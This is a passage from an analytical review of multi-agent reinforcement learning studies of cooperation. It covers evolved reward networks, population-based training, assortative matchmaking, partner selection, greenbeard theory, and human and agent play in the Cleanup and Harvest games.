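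This long memory averages out luck in who an agent's co-players were. In the coin game with half the population contributing, if a contributor and a free-rider each play once, the contributor scores higher about one time in seven because it happened to meet more generous co-players. The running average shrinks such chance differences by a factor of about 45, to about 0.01 coins, compared with the free-rider's advantage of 0.6. Over thousands of episodes, luck almost never makes a contributor look fitter than a free-rider.

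The score also counts every apple in the episode at full value, whereas the learning signal discounts later ones. Selection is therefore selfish but not short-sighted within an episode. If restraint in Harvest raised an agent's own return by the end of the episode, the genetic algorithm would select for it.

Intrinsic reward does not count towards fitness. If it did, a reward network could raise its agent's fitness by outputting a large reward at every step. Instead, a reward network can spread only if it leads its agent to collect more apples or receive fewer fines, or if its agent does well for other reasons.

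### Zero apples in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest

Under random matchmaking, the population without reward networks earned collective returns of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. The Harvest return is equivalent to 80 apples per player. The sustainability measure shows that these players collected their apples extremely quickly, which fits the explanation that everyone in Harvest picks as fast as they can. Fines cannot account for the low score, since just eight hits would take more than 400 apples' worth of reward from the group.

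When the return in Cleanup is 0, the genetic algorithm has almost no differences in fitness to select on. If no agent eats an apple or fines another, every agent has a fitness of 0, and the choice of which to copy is arbitrary. Selection can favour or remove cleaners only if some cleaning has already produced apples.

Individual reward networks did not improve the result in Cleanup under random matchmaking, but improved it moderately in Harvest. Wang and colleagues conclude that these networks help little because they tend to evolve to be selfish. This is an inference from the returns, as the paper shows the final weights only for shared reward networks.

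The reason Harvest improved at all is less clear. Players with reward networks picked more sustainably than those without, so the extra reward changed how they harvested. But players with individual reward networks fined each other more than players with a shared one, and Wang and colleagues give this as a reason the former had lower returns.

Selection on individual return does little to discourage fining. A fine takes 1 from the agent that imposes it and 50 from the target. Because the target is one of that agent's 49 rivals in the population, the rivals' average return falls by 50/49, or about 1.02, which leaves the agent very slightly ahead of its average rival. An ordinary selfish learner still has a reason not to fine, because it loses 1 immediately and may gain nothing. An individual reward network can override that reason by adding a reward when another player loses, and selection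 would hardly penalise it. This could explain the extra fining, although fines might also have restrained greedy pickers and helped the apples survive. Wang and colleagues do not test either explanation.

### Why a reward for feeding others does not spread

In a population where some agents already clean and apples grow, a mutation in one agent's reward network might make that agent gain reward when other players eat.

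1. The mutation has no immediate effect on the agent's fitness, because fitness ignores intrinsic reward.
2. As the agent trains with the new reward, it learns to spend more time cleaning. Suppose this costs it 10 apples per episode that it would otherwise have picked.
3. The cleaner river grows 30 extra apples, and the five players share them equally. Each gets 6, so the mutant is 4 apples worse off while each of its co-players is 6 better off. The group as a whole gains 20.
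4. The system keeps drawing new co-players at random. During its burn-in, the mutant meets each of the other 49 agents more than 300 times, so they all benefit about equally. Any one of them has the mutant in its group in 4 out of 49 episodes and gains about half an apple per episode on average.
5. The mutant's fitness is now about 4.5 apples below that of its average rival. The genetic algorithm is more likely to overwrite it than to copy it, and the mutation disappears with it.

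A lucky copy would not save the mutation, since random matchmaking does not bring the two mutants together any more often than strangers.

Selection on individual return removes cleaning only when the cleaner gives up more apples than it gets back. If the mutant's cleaning grew 100 extra apples instead of 30, its own share would be 20, for a net gain of 10 apples per episode. Its average rival would gain less than 2, so the mutation would spread even though other players ate most of the extra apples.

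Because the population scores 0 in Cleanup, an agent gives up no apples by going to clean the river. If it is the only cleaner, its work may feed its four co-players, but its other rivals gain nothing in that episode. Each rival meets it in only a few episodes, so the cleaner has a higher fitness than the average rival if it eats at least about a twelfth as many apples as each co-player does. Selection should therefore favour the first cleaner unless cleaning takes up nearly all its time or one agent cannot clean enough for apples to grow.

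Free-riding can explain why cleaning does not become common, but not, by itself, why a population stays at exactly 0. The difficulty of discovering cleaning may be part of the reason. Reward networks help little at that stage because their inputs are rewards, which are all 0 when nobody eats, so their output is the same whatever the agent does. The agents were capable of cleaning, since populations with individual reward networks did very well in Cleanup under assortative matchmaking.

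Evolving a separate reward for each agent can work with a different fitness measure. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in teams of two, using a training framework that Wang and colleagues later reused. Each agent evolved its own rewards for 13 kinds of game event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, while those with evolved rewards won more often than strong human players.

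Teammates in Capture the Flag win or lose together, so an agent does not fall behind its teammate by guarding the base while the teammate scores. The genetic algorithm also compared agents by estimating whether a team of two copies of one would beat a team of two copies of the other, so an agent that helped its teammate would get credit for the help it would receive from its own copy. In Cleanup, an agent's fitness rises only when it eats an apple itself, and its co-players are strangers who may or may not clean. The two experiments also differ in the game and in the inputs to the reward networks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of fitness. But the Capture the Flag result does show that PBT can evolve useful individual rewards.

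### How certain the results are

The shaded bands around the curves in Wang and colleagues' graphs show the standard error of the mean over the agents in a population. They indicate how precisely the average of the 50 agents is known, but not how much the result would change if someone trained a new population from scratch. Wang and colleagues do not report how many times they ran each condition.

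The 50 agents are not 50 independent tests, because they play with each other and the genetic algorithm turns many of them into copies of the same ancestor. In the family trees that Jaderberg and colleagues drew for two of their PBT experiments, all the final agents in each tree descended from a single initial agent. If one population happened to discover cleaning early and copied it, while another never did, each would show a narrow band around its own average, and neither band would show that the other outcome was possible.

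Runs of the same algorithm can differ a lot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one learning algorithm on a simulated running task that differed only in their random seeds. It splits the runs into two sets of five, and the average learning curves of the two sets are significantly different. Results from populations also vary. Jaderberg and colleagues used PBT to train populations of 40 agents three times on the Atari game Gravitar and reported an average best score of 4,481 ± 540. Without PBT, the score was 4,018 ± 180, so the ranges overlap.

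Later guidance asks for more than Wang and colleagues provided. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) argues that researchers who can do only a few runs should report the resulting uncertainty as an interval. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) recommends ten independent runs for experiments with groups of learning agents. Repeating a population experiment takes a lot of compute but is feasible. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) used seven seeds for populations of 32 agents in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*.

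The lack of repeat runs matters most for the moderate improvement in Harvest, which could be within the normal variation between runs. The evidence for the baseline's failure is stronger, since populations without reward networks scored equally low under assortative and random matchmaking. The failure therefore does not depend on a single population, but without repeats it is impossible to estimate how often a new population would escape the collapse.

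### Learning and selection in one algorithm

Agents in the PBT baseline learn from their own rewards and are copied based on their own returns, so either process alone could produce the low scores. Hughes and colleagues had already found that selfish learners do badly in both games without a genetic algorithm. The baseline therefore shows that selection on individual return doesn't fix selfish learners' low scores, but not that selection causes them.

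Learning can change an agent many more times than selection can. With full batches, an agent receives about 1,250 gradient updates during one burn-in period. If selfish learning teaches every agent to stay in the orchard during that time, the genetic algorithm can select only among free-riders.

However, Doulazmi and colleagues found that copying greatly improved performance on simulated robot control tasks even when the hyperparameters stayed fixed, because it replaced unlucky agents with copies of luckier ones. A high score in those tasks means that the agent controls its robot well, but in Cleanup an agent can also score highly by eating apples that others made possible, so copying high scorers could spread free-riding.

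Copying can also interrupt learning. Doulazmi and colleagues call PBT greedy because it judges agents on their current performance and may discard one that would have done better later. It could, for example, discard an agent that is still learning to clean and return to the orchard in time to eat. In *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) note that the interval between rounds of copying can substantially affect the results of every PBT variant and that there was no established way to choose it. Wang and colleagues report only one burn-in length. A longer one would protect slow learners, but it would also give them more time to learn to free-ride from selfish rewards.

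Jaderberg and colleagues tested the parts of PBT by switching them off on four tasks in a 3D environment, using populations of 20 agents and a scale on which human performance is 100. The average score was 58 with no copying, 55 when agents copied only network weights, 43 when they copied only hyperparameters, and 68 when they copied both. Copying both worked better than copying either alone, so the full algorithm's effect in Cleanup cannot be worked out by adding up the effects of its parts.

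Mintz and Fu (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, varied learning and selection separately in a public goods game. Their agents used Q-learning, which estimates the reward from each action and usually picks the one with the higher estimate. At each step, every agent also had some probability of dying and being replaced by another agent's offspring, and agents with higher rewards were more likely to reproduce. Setting the probability of death to zero left only learning. In one set of simulations, more frequent replacement increased contributions at some levels of exploration and made little difference at others.

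They also found that selfish learners do not always learn to make the selfish choice. In one game without replacement, each contributor gave up 1 and got back 0.9, so contributing always lost 0.1. With a high learning rate and little weight on future rewards, five agents still contributed 85% of the time. The loss was small compared with the variation in reward caused by the other agents' choices. A fitness score averaged over thousands of episodes would be much better at detecting such a difference, so adding selection could reduce cooperation that persisted under learning alone. This game has no map and the agents remember nothing about earlier rounds except their estimates, so it cannot show which process matters more in Cleanup.

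Wang and colleagues' PBT baseline appears to have no published replication. The closest check is *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), which reports on populations of selfish agents in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, a variant of Harvest. The agents' learning curves closely resembled those of selfish groups in earlier studies. This supports the finding that selfish agents do badly in such games, but it does not isolate the effect of copying by individual return. Measuring that effect would require training the same 50 selfish agents with the same random matchmaking but no copying. If they also ended at 0 and 400, the genetic algorithm would have made no difference to the outcome, whereas better results would mean that selection had made it worse.

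## Matching cooperators with cooperators

Random matchmaking spreads the benefits of a cleaner's work evenly over its rivals. In some of their populations, Wang and colleagues instead grouped agents that had recently cooperated to about the same degree.

### Ranking the pool

The ranking depends on a cooperativeness score, whose definition differs between the two games. In Cleanup, the score is the number of steps on which the agent chose to clean during the last episode.

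Suppose ten agents are waiting to form two groups, and four of them clean regularly. In the last column of the table, those four count as contributors in the coin game, where each contribution costs 1 and pays 0.4 to everyone in the group.

| Group | Cleaning steps in the last episode | Coin-game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| First | 300, 280, 250, 240, 40 | 1.6 for each of the four cleaners, 2.6 for the fifth agent |
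| Second | 30, 10, 10, 0, 0 | 1 each |

Four cleaners cannot fill a group of five, so one free-rider joins them and earns more than anyone else. But the six free-riders average 1.27, while the cleaners earn 1.6. Three quarters of a cleaner's co-players clean, compared with an average of one sixth for a free-rider. The assortment is the difference between these fractions, about 0.58, which is well above the 3/8 needed for cleaners to start earning more than free-riders on average.

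The agent ranked last in the first group gets the most reward, so selection may favour agents that clean just enough to stay there. This could even help in Cleanup, because a group whose members all spent the episode at the river would pick few apples. An agent that stops cleaning drops in the ranking after one episode.

Harvest has no cleaning to count, so the system compares each agent's return with the players' mean. The further an agent falls below the mean, the more cooperative it is ranked. If five players earn 120, 100, 80, 60 and 40, the mean is 80 and the player with 40 ranks as the most cooperative.

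That player may have left apples unpicked so that the patch could recover. It may also be bad at picking apples, or it may be a greedy player that picked 90 apples and took one fine of 50. The bad picker does little damage in a group of restrained players, because the apples it misses can still seed new ones. The greedy player strips the patches of whichever group it joins.

The Harvest score has another weakness if the mean covers only the agent's own group. Once the system has sorted the agents well, restrained agents might earn 200 each in one group while greedy agents earn 80 each in another. Every agent's return then equals its group's mean, so the next ranking cannot separate the two types. Real returns vary more than this, so some sorting would probably remain.

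### Why matching alone was not enough

Assortative matchmaking without reward networks did no better than the PBT baseline in either game. When each agent also had its own evolving reward network, performance was very high, similar to that of the agents Hughes and colleagues had trained with a penalty for unequal rewards. Individual reward networks had also failed in Cleanup under random matchmaking, so neither method worked there alone.

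Wang and colleagues write in their discussion that assortative matchmaking was "sufficient" for cooperation where honest signals were available, but in their results it was sufficient only for agents that also had reward networks.

It is fairly clear why reward networks need matching. The mutation from the previous section costs an agent 10 apples per episode and grows 30 for its group to share, so a lone mutant ends up 4 apples worse off. If chance produces a second mutant, assortative matchmaking tends to put the two together, and each then gives up 10 apples and gets 12 back, a net gain of 2. Their three co-players gain 12 each, but the other 45 agents in the population gain nothing. A mutant's average rival therefore gains only about 0.8, so the genetic algorithm favours the mutation. In a group of five mutants, each gains 20.

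It is harder to establish why matching needs reward networks, but a plausible explanation is that the benefit of good co-players arrives too late for a selfish agent to learn from it. An agent that cleans in one episode gets better co-players in the next, but its learning signal discounts reward by 1% per step. Even if that signal carried over between episodes, an apple 1,000 steps away would count for about 0.00004 of an apple now. Within the current episode, co-players who clean make it more tempting to stay in the orchard, because there are more apples to pick.

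Fitness averaged over many episodes includes the benefit of cleaning, so the genetic algorithm could copy an agent that cleans, along with its trained policy network. But selfish learning would keep adjusting that network and could train the agent to stop cleaning before the next round of copying. A reward network's weights change only through copying and mutation, so an agent that inherits a reward for feeding others still has that reward if it stops cleaning, and can relearn the habit.

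On this interpretation, matching makes cooperation advantageous over many episodes, and the reward network translates that long-run advantage into rewards an agent can learn from within one episode. The experiment does not isolate this mechanism. Reward networks might instead help agents discover cleaning, or make agents differ enough for the ranking to be meaningful. Wang and colleagues could have tested the role of inheritance by giving agents random reward networks that never evolved. If those agents had also cooperated under assortative matchmaking, inheriting a reward network would not have been necessary for cooperation.

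### Agents that choose their own partners

If the delay is the problem, selfish learners should do better when good behaviour brings them better partners soon enough to affect what they learn. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), agents chose partners in every round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their only rewards were the game's usual payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

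In each round, every agent first saw every other agent's last action and chose a partner. The chosen agent could not refuse, and several agents could choose the same one. Each pair then played one game, in which both players again knew only the other's last action. Every agent had one neural network for choosing partners and another for playing, and trained both by Q-learning.

An agent plays more games when others choose it. An agent that chooses one cooperator and is chosen by two others earns 9 by cooperating in all three games. A defector that nobody chooses plays only the game it starts and earns at most 4. The gains from being chosen arrive a round or two after the agent cooperates, within the same episode, so an ordinary selfish learner can connect them with its earlier cooperation.

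In the control condition, where agents met at random, they quickly learned to defect and never learned to cooperate. With partner choice, the average over 14 runs went through several stages:

1. Agents learned to defect, because they had not yet learned whom to choose.
2. After about 2,500 episodes, they had become better at finding cooperators and mostly exploited them.
3. From about 5,000 episodes, exploitation declined as more agents learned tit-for-tat. By episode 10,000, mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and 90% of the chosen partners had cooperated in their last game.
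4. After about 15,000 episodes, a large majority of games ended in mutual cooperation.

Tit-for-tat agents made this possible by defecting against agents that had just defected. But punishing a defector also counts as a defection on the punisher's own record, so others are less likely to choose that agent in the next round. In the third stage, agents that always cooperated therefore earned more than tit-for-tat agents. Anastassacos and colleagues still consider tit-for-tat essential, because without it the unconditional cooperators would be easy to exploit.

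The result also depended on how often agents tried actions at random. More exploration took the population through the stages faster but left it less cooperative. With too little exploration, the population did not reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

Agents can learn to cooperate with far less choice than this. In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Leung and Turrini, 2024), 20 selfish learners could control who they played with only by staying with their current partner or leaving. If either partner left, both were randomly matched with other available agents. Exploiting a cooperator gave a reward of 5 in this version of the game. Many agents learned to stay with cooperators and leave defectors, a rule known as out-for-tat. The cooperation rate reached nearly 80% after 100,000 episodes and settled around 85% in longer runs.

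When Leung and Turrini imposed out-for-tat on every agent, mutual defection declined sooner, but the final level of cooperation was similar, at just over 80%. The agents could learn a good rule for choosing partners without a designer imposing it. They learned this rule faster than they learned to cooperate, probably because it is easier to learn. An agent always benefits from staying with a cooperator and loses nothing by leaving a defector.

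### Partner choice needs a varied population

These simulations don't show which conditions cooperation requires. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) derives them mathematically for a simpler case, a large population of agents that learn by policy gradient. This method makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. Each agent keeps its probability of cooperating fixed during an episode and adjusts it afterwards. Cooperating gives the partner $b$, while defecting gives the agent $c$, with $b > c > 0$.

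Russell and colleagues impose out-for-tat as a rule, so the agents do not choose their partners or learn when to leave. An agent keeps its partner only if both cooperated, and otherwise gets a new one at random. An episode needs at least two rounds for this rule to have any effect.

Suppose the first partner cooperates with probability $y$, which varies across the population with mean $\mu$. If an agent cooperates in the first round, it keeps this partner with probability $y$ and otherwise draws a new one. The chance that its partner cooperates in the second round is therefore, on average,

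$$\mathrm{E}\big[\,y\cdot y + (1-y)\,\mu\,\big] = \mu + \mathrm{Var}(y).$$

If the agent defects in the first round, the pair always splits and the chance is just $\mu$. First-round cooperation thus raises the expected reward in the second round by $b\,\mathrm{Var}(y)$. Cooperating also costs $c$ in each of the two rounds, so its total advantage is

$$\Delta G = b\,\mathrm{Var}(y) - 2c.$$

If every agent cooperates with the same probability, the variance is zero and cooperating only lowers an agent's own reward. A new partner is just as likely to cooperate as the old one, so an agent loses nothing when its partner leaves. Keeping a good partner becomes more valuable as agents differ more in how often they cooperate.

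The condition is Hamilton's rule in another form. In the first round, an agent that always cooperates is no more likely to have a cooperating partner than one that always defects, but in the second round the probability is higher by $\mathrm{Var}(y)$. The average assortment over the two rounds is therefore $\mathrm{Var}(y)/2$, and cooperation earns a higher reward than defection when $b\,\mathrm{Var}(y)/2 > c$.

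The requirement is hard to meet when partnerships are short. The variance in agents' probability of cooperating is at most 1/4, which occurs when half the agents always cooperate and half always defect. So two rounds can be enough only if $b$ is more than eight times $c$. (Russell and colleagues state a bound of four times, which is true but weaker than their formula implies.) The payoffs used by Anastassacos and colleagues correspond to $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, which would not meet the requirement in two rounds. Longer episodes make it easier to meet because a cooperating pair benefits over more rounds.

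The opposite rule works just as well over two rounds. If pairs stay together only when both defect, a cooperator always gets a new partner, while a defector risks another round with a partner that tends to defect. The advantage of cooperating is again $b\,\mathrm{Var}(y) - 2c$. Russell and colleagues prove that always keeping the same partner and always switching both lead to universal defection under the average dynamics.

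Partner selection does not lead to universal cooperation under these dynamics either. If the population starts with enough variance, every agent that sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects becomes more cooperative. But the agents become more alike as they approach full cooperation, which reduces the value of keeping a good partner. Cooperation stops rising when $b\,\mathrm{Var}(y)$ falls to $2c$.

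Russell and colleagues checked an extended version of the model, which includes the randomness of learning, against 30 simulations of 1,000 agents. The gain from cooperation was 30 times its cost ($b = 3$, $c = 0.1$). The predicted spread of strategies closely matched the simulated one for all four partner rules. The two rules that made staying with a partner depend on behaviour produced one cluster of cooperators and one of defectors, while the other two produced defection.

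At these payoffs, the formula for the average dynamics requires a variance of about 0.067 for a cooperative cluster to form. A cluster formed in the main simulations even though they started with a variance of only 0.05, probably because chance differences in experience pushed the agents' strategies apart. In another test, all agents began with a 50% chance of cooperating, and a cooperative cluster formed only when the learning rate was high enough for such differences to grow. A population can therefore develop the necessary variance while learning.

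Copying can also make the agents in Wang and colleagues' population nearly identical. Their ranking then mostly reflects luck, so grouping them by rank achieves little. Mutation and separate learning make the copies differ again, but if copying outpaces both, assortative matchmaking may stop working even when the score measures cooperation well.

### Who needs to know what

Under assortative matchmaking, a central system has all the information, and the agents need not know how their co-players have behaved or even that they are being sorted. In the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, every agent knows everyone's last action. Leung and Turrini's agents see only their current partner's last action, even if the partner is new and that action was toward another agent.

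In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues found that agents that remembered only what others had done to them did not sustain widespread cooperation. The share of games with mutual cooperation stayed below 20% when only the choosing agent learned from its choice of partner, and rose to just over 40% when both agents in the pair did. The agents mostly returned to partners they already knew, choosing an average of only 1.5 different partners per episode. This left them exposed when a familiar partner changed its strategy.

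Letting one randomly selected bystander see the actions in each game made a large difference. In a population of 30, mutual cooperation exceeded 90%, and agents chose more than four different partners on average. With 50 agents, cooperation fell to about 85%, but adding a second bystander raised it above 90% again. So partner choice can work without public records of everyone's behaviour.

Agents can also learn to cooperate when they know nothing about a new partner. *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) returned to the game in which agents can only stay or leave, but hid a new partner's past. Agents learned to defect in the first game with a stranger and then stay. From the second game on, most cooperated with a partner that had cooperated, and many left one that had defected. The paper calls the first game a "hazing period". It discourages agents from changing partners,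 because every new partnership starts with mutual defection, which gives each agent a reward of 1 instead of 3. Cooperation still came to dominate, though it stabilised only after about a million episodes.

### What an excluded defector can do

In Wang and colleagues' populations, a low-ranked agent spends the whole episode with other low-ranked agents. It cannot look for a better group or force its way into one, and it can get better partners only by scoring higher next time.

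In the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, a defector that nobody chooses can still choose a cooperator, which has to accept. The defector loses the extra games that popular agents get, but cooperators cannot avoid it, so they need tit-for-tat to protect themselves.

If agents can leave their partners, a defector can exploit one and move on before that partner responds. Late in Leung and Turrini's simulations, defectors made most of the decisions to switch. But defectors gain little by leaving when cooperative pairs stay together, because the agents still available are mainly those whose partnerships have just broken up. A defector may even get the same partner back if no one else is available.

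### From pairs to groups of five

None of these partner-selection experiments used a five-player grid game. Leung and colleagues propose common-pool resource problems, which include Harvest, as a future test, and Wang and colleagues suggest letting assortative matchmaking emerge by itself instead of imposing it. There are several reasons to doubt that the results for pairs would carry over unchanged to a five-player game.

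Retaliation is less precise in a group. In a two-player game, an agent that defects against a defector hurts only that defector. In Cleanup, an agent that stops cleaning because one co-player is free-riding also takes apples away from the other three, who may be cleaners. Tit-for-tat agents that respond to less cleaning by cleaning less could then lead each other to clean less and less. The fining beam can single out one player, but firing it reduces the user's own reward by 1.

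Popular partners also become crowded. Anastassacos and colleagues let any number of agents choose the same cooperator, and each agent plays a full game with it. But an orchard has limited apples, so every extra player that joins a hard-working cleaner leaves fewer for the rest. A group game therefore needs a rule for who gets to join the cleaner's group, since free-riders want to join as much as other cleaners do.

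It is also less obvious which actions agents should judge each other by. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, they can tell from one game whether a player cooperated. In Cleanup, a good group member may clean for 200 steps and pick apples for the other 800, so agents that chose partners only by how long they cleaned might avoid useful pickers. In Harvest, agents would have to recognise restraint from the apples a player did not take.

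Finally, agents in Cleanup have to learn to connect their behaviour with its social consequences over a much longer time. Anastassacos and colleagues use the same discount factor as Wang and colleagues, but their agents get another chance to attract a partner after one round rather than 1,000 steps. If Cleanup agents could choose groups only between episodes, selfish learners would probably have the same problem they had under assortative matchmaking. Letting them change groups every 50 steps would bring the reward for cleaning soon enough to affect learning, since an apple 50 steps away still counts for about 60% of its value. Comparing the two versions, without any reward networks, would test whether the delay explains why matching alone failed.

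## Where an honest signal of cooperativeness comes from

Cooperators can group together or leave free-riders only if someone knows who cooperates. The agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment didn't have to find this out, because the software provided two kinds of accurate information.

The matchmaker used each agent's record of cleaning or returns, which the agents never saw. The reward networks instead received the exact recent reward of every player in the episode. In the version that worked best, each input was a running total that faded by 2.5% per step, so an apple counted for half as much after about 27 steps.

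Rewards show which agents have eaten, but not which have cooperated. In Cleanup, a player that has spent the last 200 steps cleaning the river and one that has stood still both have a recent reward near zero, so a reward network cannot tell them apart. An agent also cannot tell from a count of its cleaning steps whether its work fed anyone. Taking away the matchmaker removes only the information about behaviour; even the shared reward networks, which worked with random matchmaking, depended on exact rewards.

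Wang and colleagues assumed that agents know each other's rewards perfectly, so that the quality of the signals would not obscure the effects of evolution. They acknowledge that agents in the real world rarely have this knowledge. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) removes this assumption for agents that learn without evolving, in games that include Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent sees what its co-players do but not what they earn, and estimates their outcomes from its own rewards. These estimates provide the benefits of knowing the true rewards in some settings but not others. One difficulty is that players may value the same outcome differently.

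### Green beards and false beards

Wang and colleagues call their assortative matchmaking a "Greenbeard" strategy. The idea goes back to 1964, when William Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible marker, lets them recognise the marker in others, and makes them help those who have it. Richard Dawkins later pictured the marker as a green beard.

*Greenbeards* (Gardner and West, 2010) shows that such a gene can spread in a well-mixed population at any frequency, as long as the help raises the recipient's fitness more than it lowers the helper's. The carriers need not be related, but they must inherit the marker, the ability to recognize it and the helping behavior together.

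Suppose individuals meet in random pairs, and helping costs 1 and gives the partner 3. True greenbeards help any partner with a beard. Falsebeards have the beard but never help. Everyone else is beardless and neither gives nor receives help. If a fraction $p$ of the population are true greenbeards and a fraction $f$ are falsebeards, the average payoffs are

$$\text{true: } 3p - (p+f), \qquad \text{false: } 3p, \qquad \text{beardless: } 0.$$

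| True | False | Beardless | A true greenbeard earns | A falsebeard earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | one mutant | 50% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0% | 80% | 20% | – | 0 |

A falsebeard always earns $p + f$ more than a true greenbeard, so falsebeards displace true greenbeards whatever the mix. Once falsebeards outnumber true greenbeards by more than two to one, true greenbeards do worse than individuals with no beard. Eventually nobody helps, and the beard carries no information. Gardner and West likewise find that selection favours a mutation that switches off the helping but leaves the beard, whatever the mutation's frequency.

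Greenbeards exist, mostly in microbes, where one molecule can do several of the jobs. In the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, cells with the *csa* gene stick to each other and form a fruiting body together, while cells without it get left out. A mutant cannot easily stay sticky without cooperating, but cheats can still arise in this species. Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024), in *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, studied a different pair of genes, one for a signal and one for its receptor. When they mixed normal cells with mutants lacking the receptor gene, the mutants produced more spores and more of the normal cells ended up in the stalk, which does not reproduce.

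Wang and colleagues cite a fire ant gene as natural evidence for assortative matchmaking, but the gene spreads by harming non-carriers. According to Gardner and West, worker ants that carry it smell whether a prospective queen carries it too, and decapitate her if she does not. In a well-mixed population, selection works against a harmful greenbeard like this one while it is rare.

They also object to a 2006 model by Vincent Jansen and Minus van Baalen, another source Wang and colleagues use for the greenbeard idea. Jansen and van Baalen concluded that greenbeards could be much more common than biologists assumed. But the genes for the beard and for helping are not closely linked in their model, so Gardner and West classify it as kin recognition. In kin recognition, a shared marker indicates that two individuals are probably related, and selection favors helping because of that relatedness.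 The agents in the population of 50 are often copies of one another, so a marker could reveal common descent. It would predict cleaning only as long as the descendants still cleaned.

Learning makes the link between a visible trait and cooperation weaker than it is in biology. Suppose agents inherited a visible colour and the matchmaker sorted them by it. PBT copies agents whole, so a copied cleaner would at first have both the colour and the habit of cleaning. If its reward were selfish, it could then learn to stay in the orchard while keeping the colour, and so become a falsebeard within its own lifetime, without any mutation.

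### What keeps a signal honest

The beard has to lower a falsebeard's fitness by more than it lowers a true greenbeard's, and the difference has to exceed what the falsebeard saves by not helping. If the beard lowers both equally, falsebeards are still ahead by $p + f$.

Past behaviour is a better signal of cooperativeness than an arbitrary marker such as a green beard, because an agent can build a record of helping only by helping. The matchmaker in Cleanup ranked agents by how many steps they had spent cleaning, so its ranking was closer to a reputation. To score 250, an agent had to spend 250 steps cleaning that it could have spent picking apples.

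Agents may be able to cheat even on this score, because it counts the steps on which an agent chose to clean, not the waste it removed. If shots that hit nothing also count, an agent could fire the cleaning beam while standing in the orchard. It would lose some picking time but avoid the trip to the river, and its shots would benefit nobody. Counting the waste removed would prevent this.

Gardner and West make a similar criticism of theories in which people recognise cooperators by how often they smile or laugh. Those theories don't explain what would prevent a cheat from smiling as well. Records of past behaviour avoid this problem, but someone has to witness the behaviour, remember who did it and report it truthfully.

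### People who can see who cleans

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) tested how people play Cleanup when they can track each other's contributions and when they cannot. The 120 participants played in 24 groups of five. Each group played 14 episodes of about two minutes, seven in each condition, and half the groups played the anonymous condition first. Participants earned half a penny per point. A player who fined someone lost 4 points, and the target lost 40.

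In the identifiable condition, each player had their own colour and the screen showed a bar for each player's contribution. In the anonymous condition, the other players looked alike and participants saw only their own bar. The bars were always accurate, so here too the experimenters supplied the honest signal.

McKee and colleagues ran the same comparison with learning agents. The table gives averages per group and episode. The game's settings differed between people and agents, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

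| | Anonymous | Identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| People: cleaning steps | 337 | 396 |
| People: points | 982 | 1,227 |
| Agents: cleaning steps | 299 | 422 |
| Agents: points | 339 | 604 |

When people could identify each other, they cleaned about 18% more and earned 25% more. McKee and colleagues describe the anonymous groups as failing to organise, but those groups still did far better than groups in which all five players did little cleaning. Every episode began with a clean river and a full orchard, so some apples grew even if nobody cleaned. In the episodes with little cleaning, each player picked about 110 apples, or 550 for the group.

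In the identifiable condition, players could both recognise each other and see exact contributions, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes. In a questionnaire, participants reported more concern in this condition about what others thought of their cleaning, averaging 4.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 1.8. This fits a reputational explanation, though being able to recognise and fine free-riders may also have helped.

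The human data also show the conflict between individual and group interests. Within a group, each cleaning step a player took above the group's average was associated with 0.97 fewer apples relative to groupmates. Across groups, each additional cleaning step in the group's average was associated with 3.69 more apples per player.

These two numbers give a rough estimate of how cleaning affected the cleaner and its groupmates. If one player cleans for five more steps, the group's average cleaning rises by one step. If both relationships are causal, each groupmate then gains about 4.7 apples and the cleaner loses about 0.2, which leaves the cleaner almost 5 apples behind. An algorithm that copied the best player in each group would therefore select strongly against cleaning, whereas one that compared players across many randomly formed groups would select against it only weakly. The estimate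 may well be too favourable to cleaning, because skilful groups may both clean more and pick more apples.

The effect of cleaning on a player's own harvest also depended on what the others did. McKee and colleagues counted a player as a cooperator if they cleaned for at least 76 of the 2,000 steps. A lone cooperator picked about 150 apples, more than the 110 each player got when nobody cooperated. But a defector among four cooperators picked about 466, compared with 372 each when all five cooperated. So the human version of Cleanup gave players a reason to defect when everyone else cooperated (greed), but not when everyone else defected (fear).

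### Agents that care about their reputation

The agents in McKee and colleagues' model learned by reinforcement, with no genetic algorithm. The researchers trained 120 of them for each condition and drew five at random for every episode. Each agent's learning signal was its reward from the game plus an intrinsic reward,

$$-\alpha \max(\bar{c} - c_{\text{self}},\, 0) - \beta \max(c_{\text{self}} - \bar{c},\, 0),$$

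where $c_{\text{self}}$ is the agent's own recent cleaning and $\bar{c}$ is the group's average. With $\alpha$ around 2.7 and $\beta$ around 0.18, cleaning less than average is about 15 times as unpleasant as cleaning more than average by the same amount. In the identifiable condition, every agent knew what all its co-players had contributed. In the anonymous one, it knew this only for players within nine cells.

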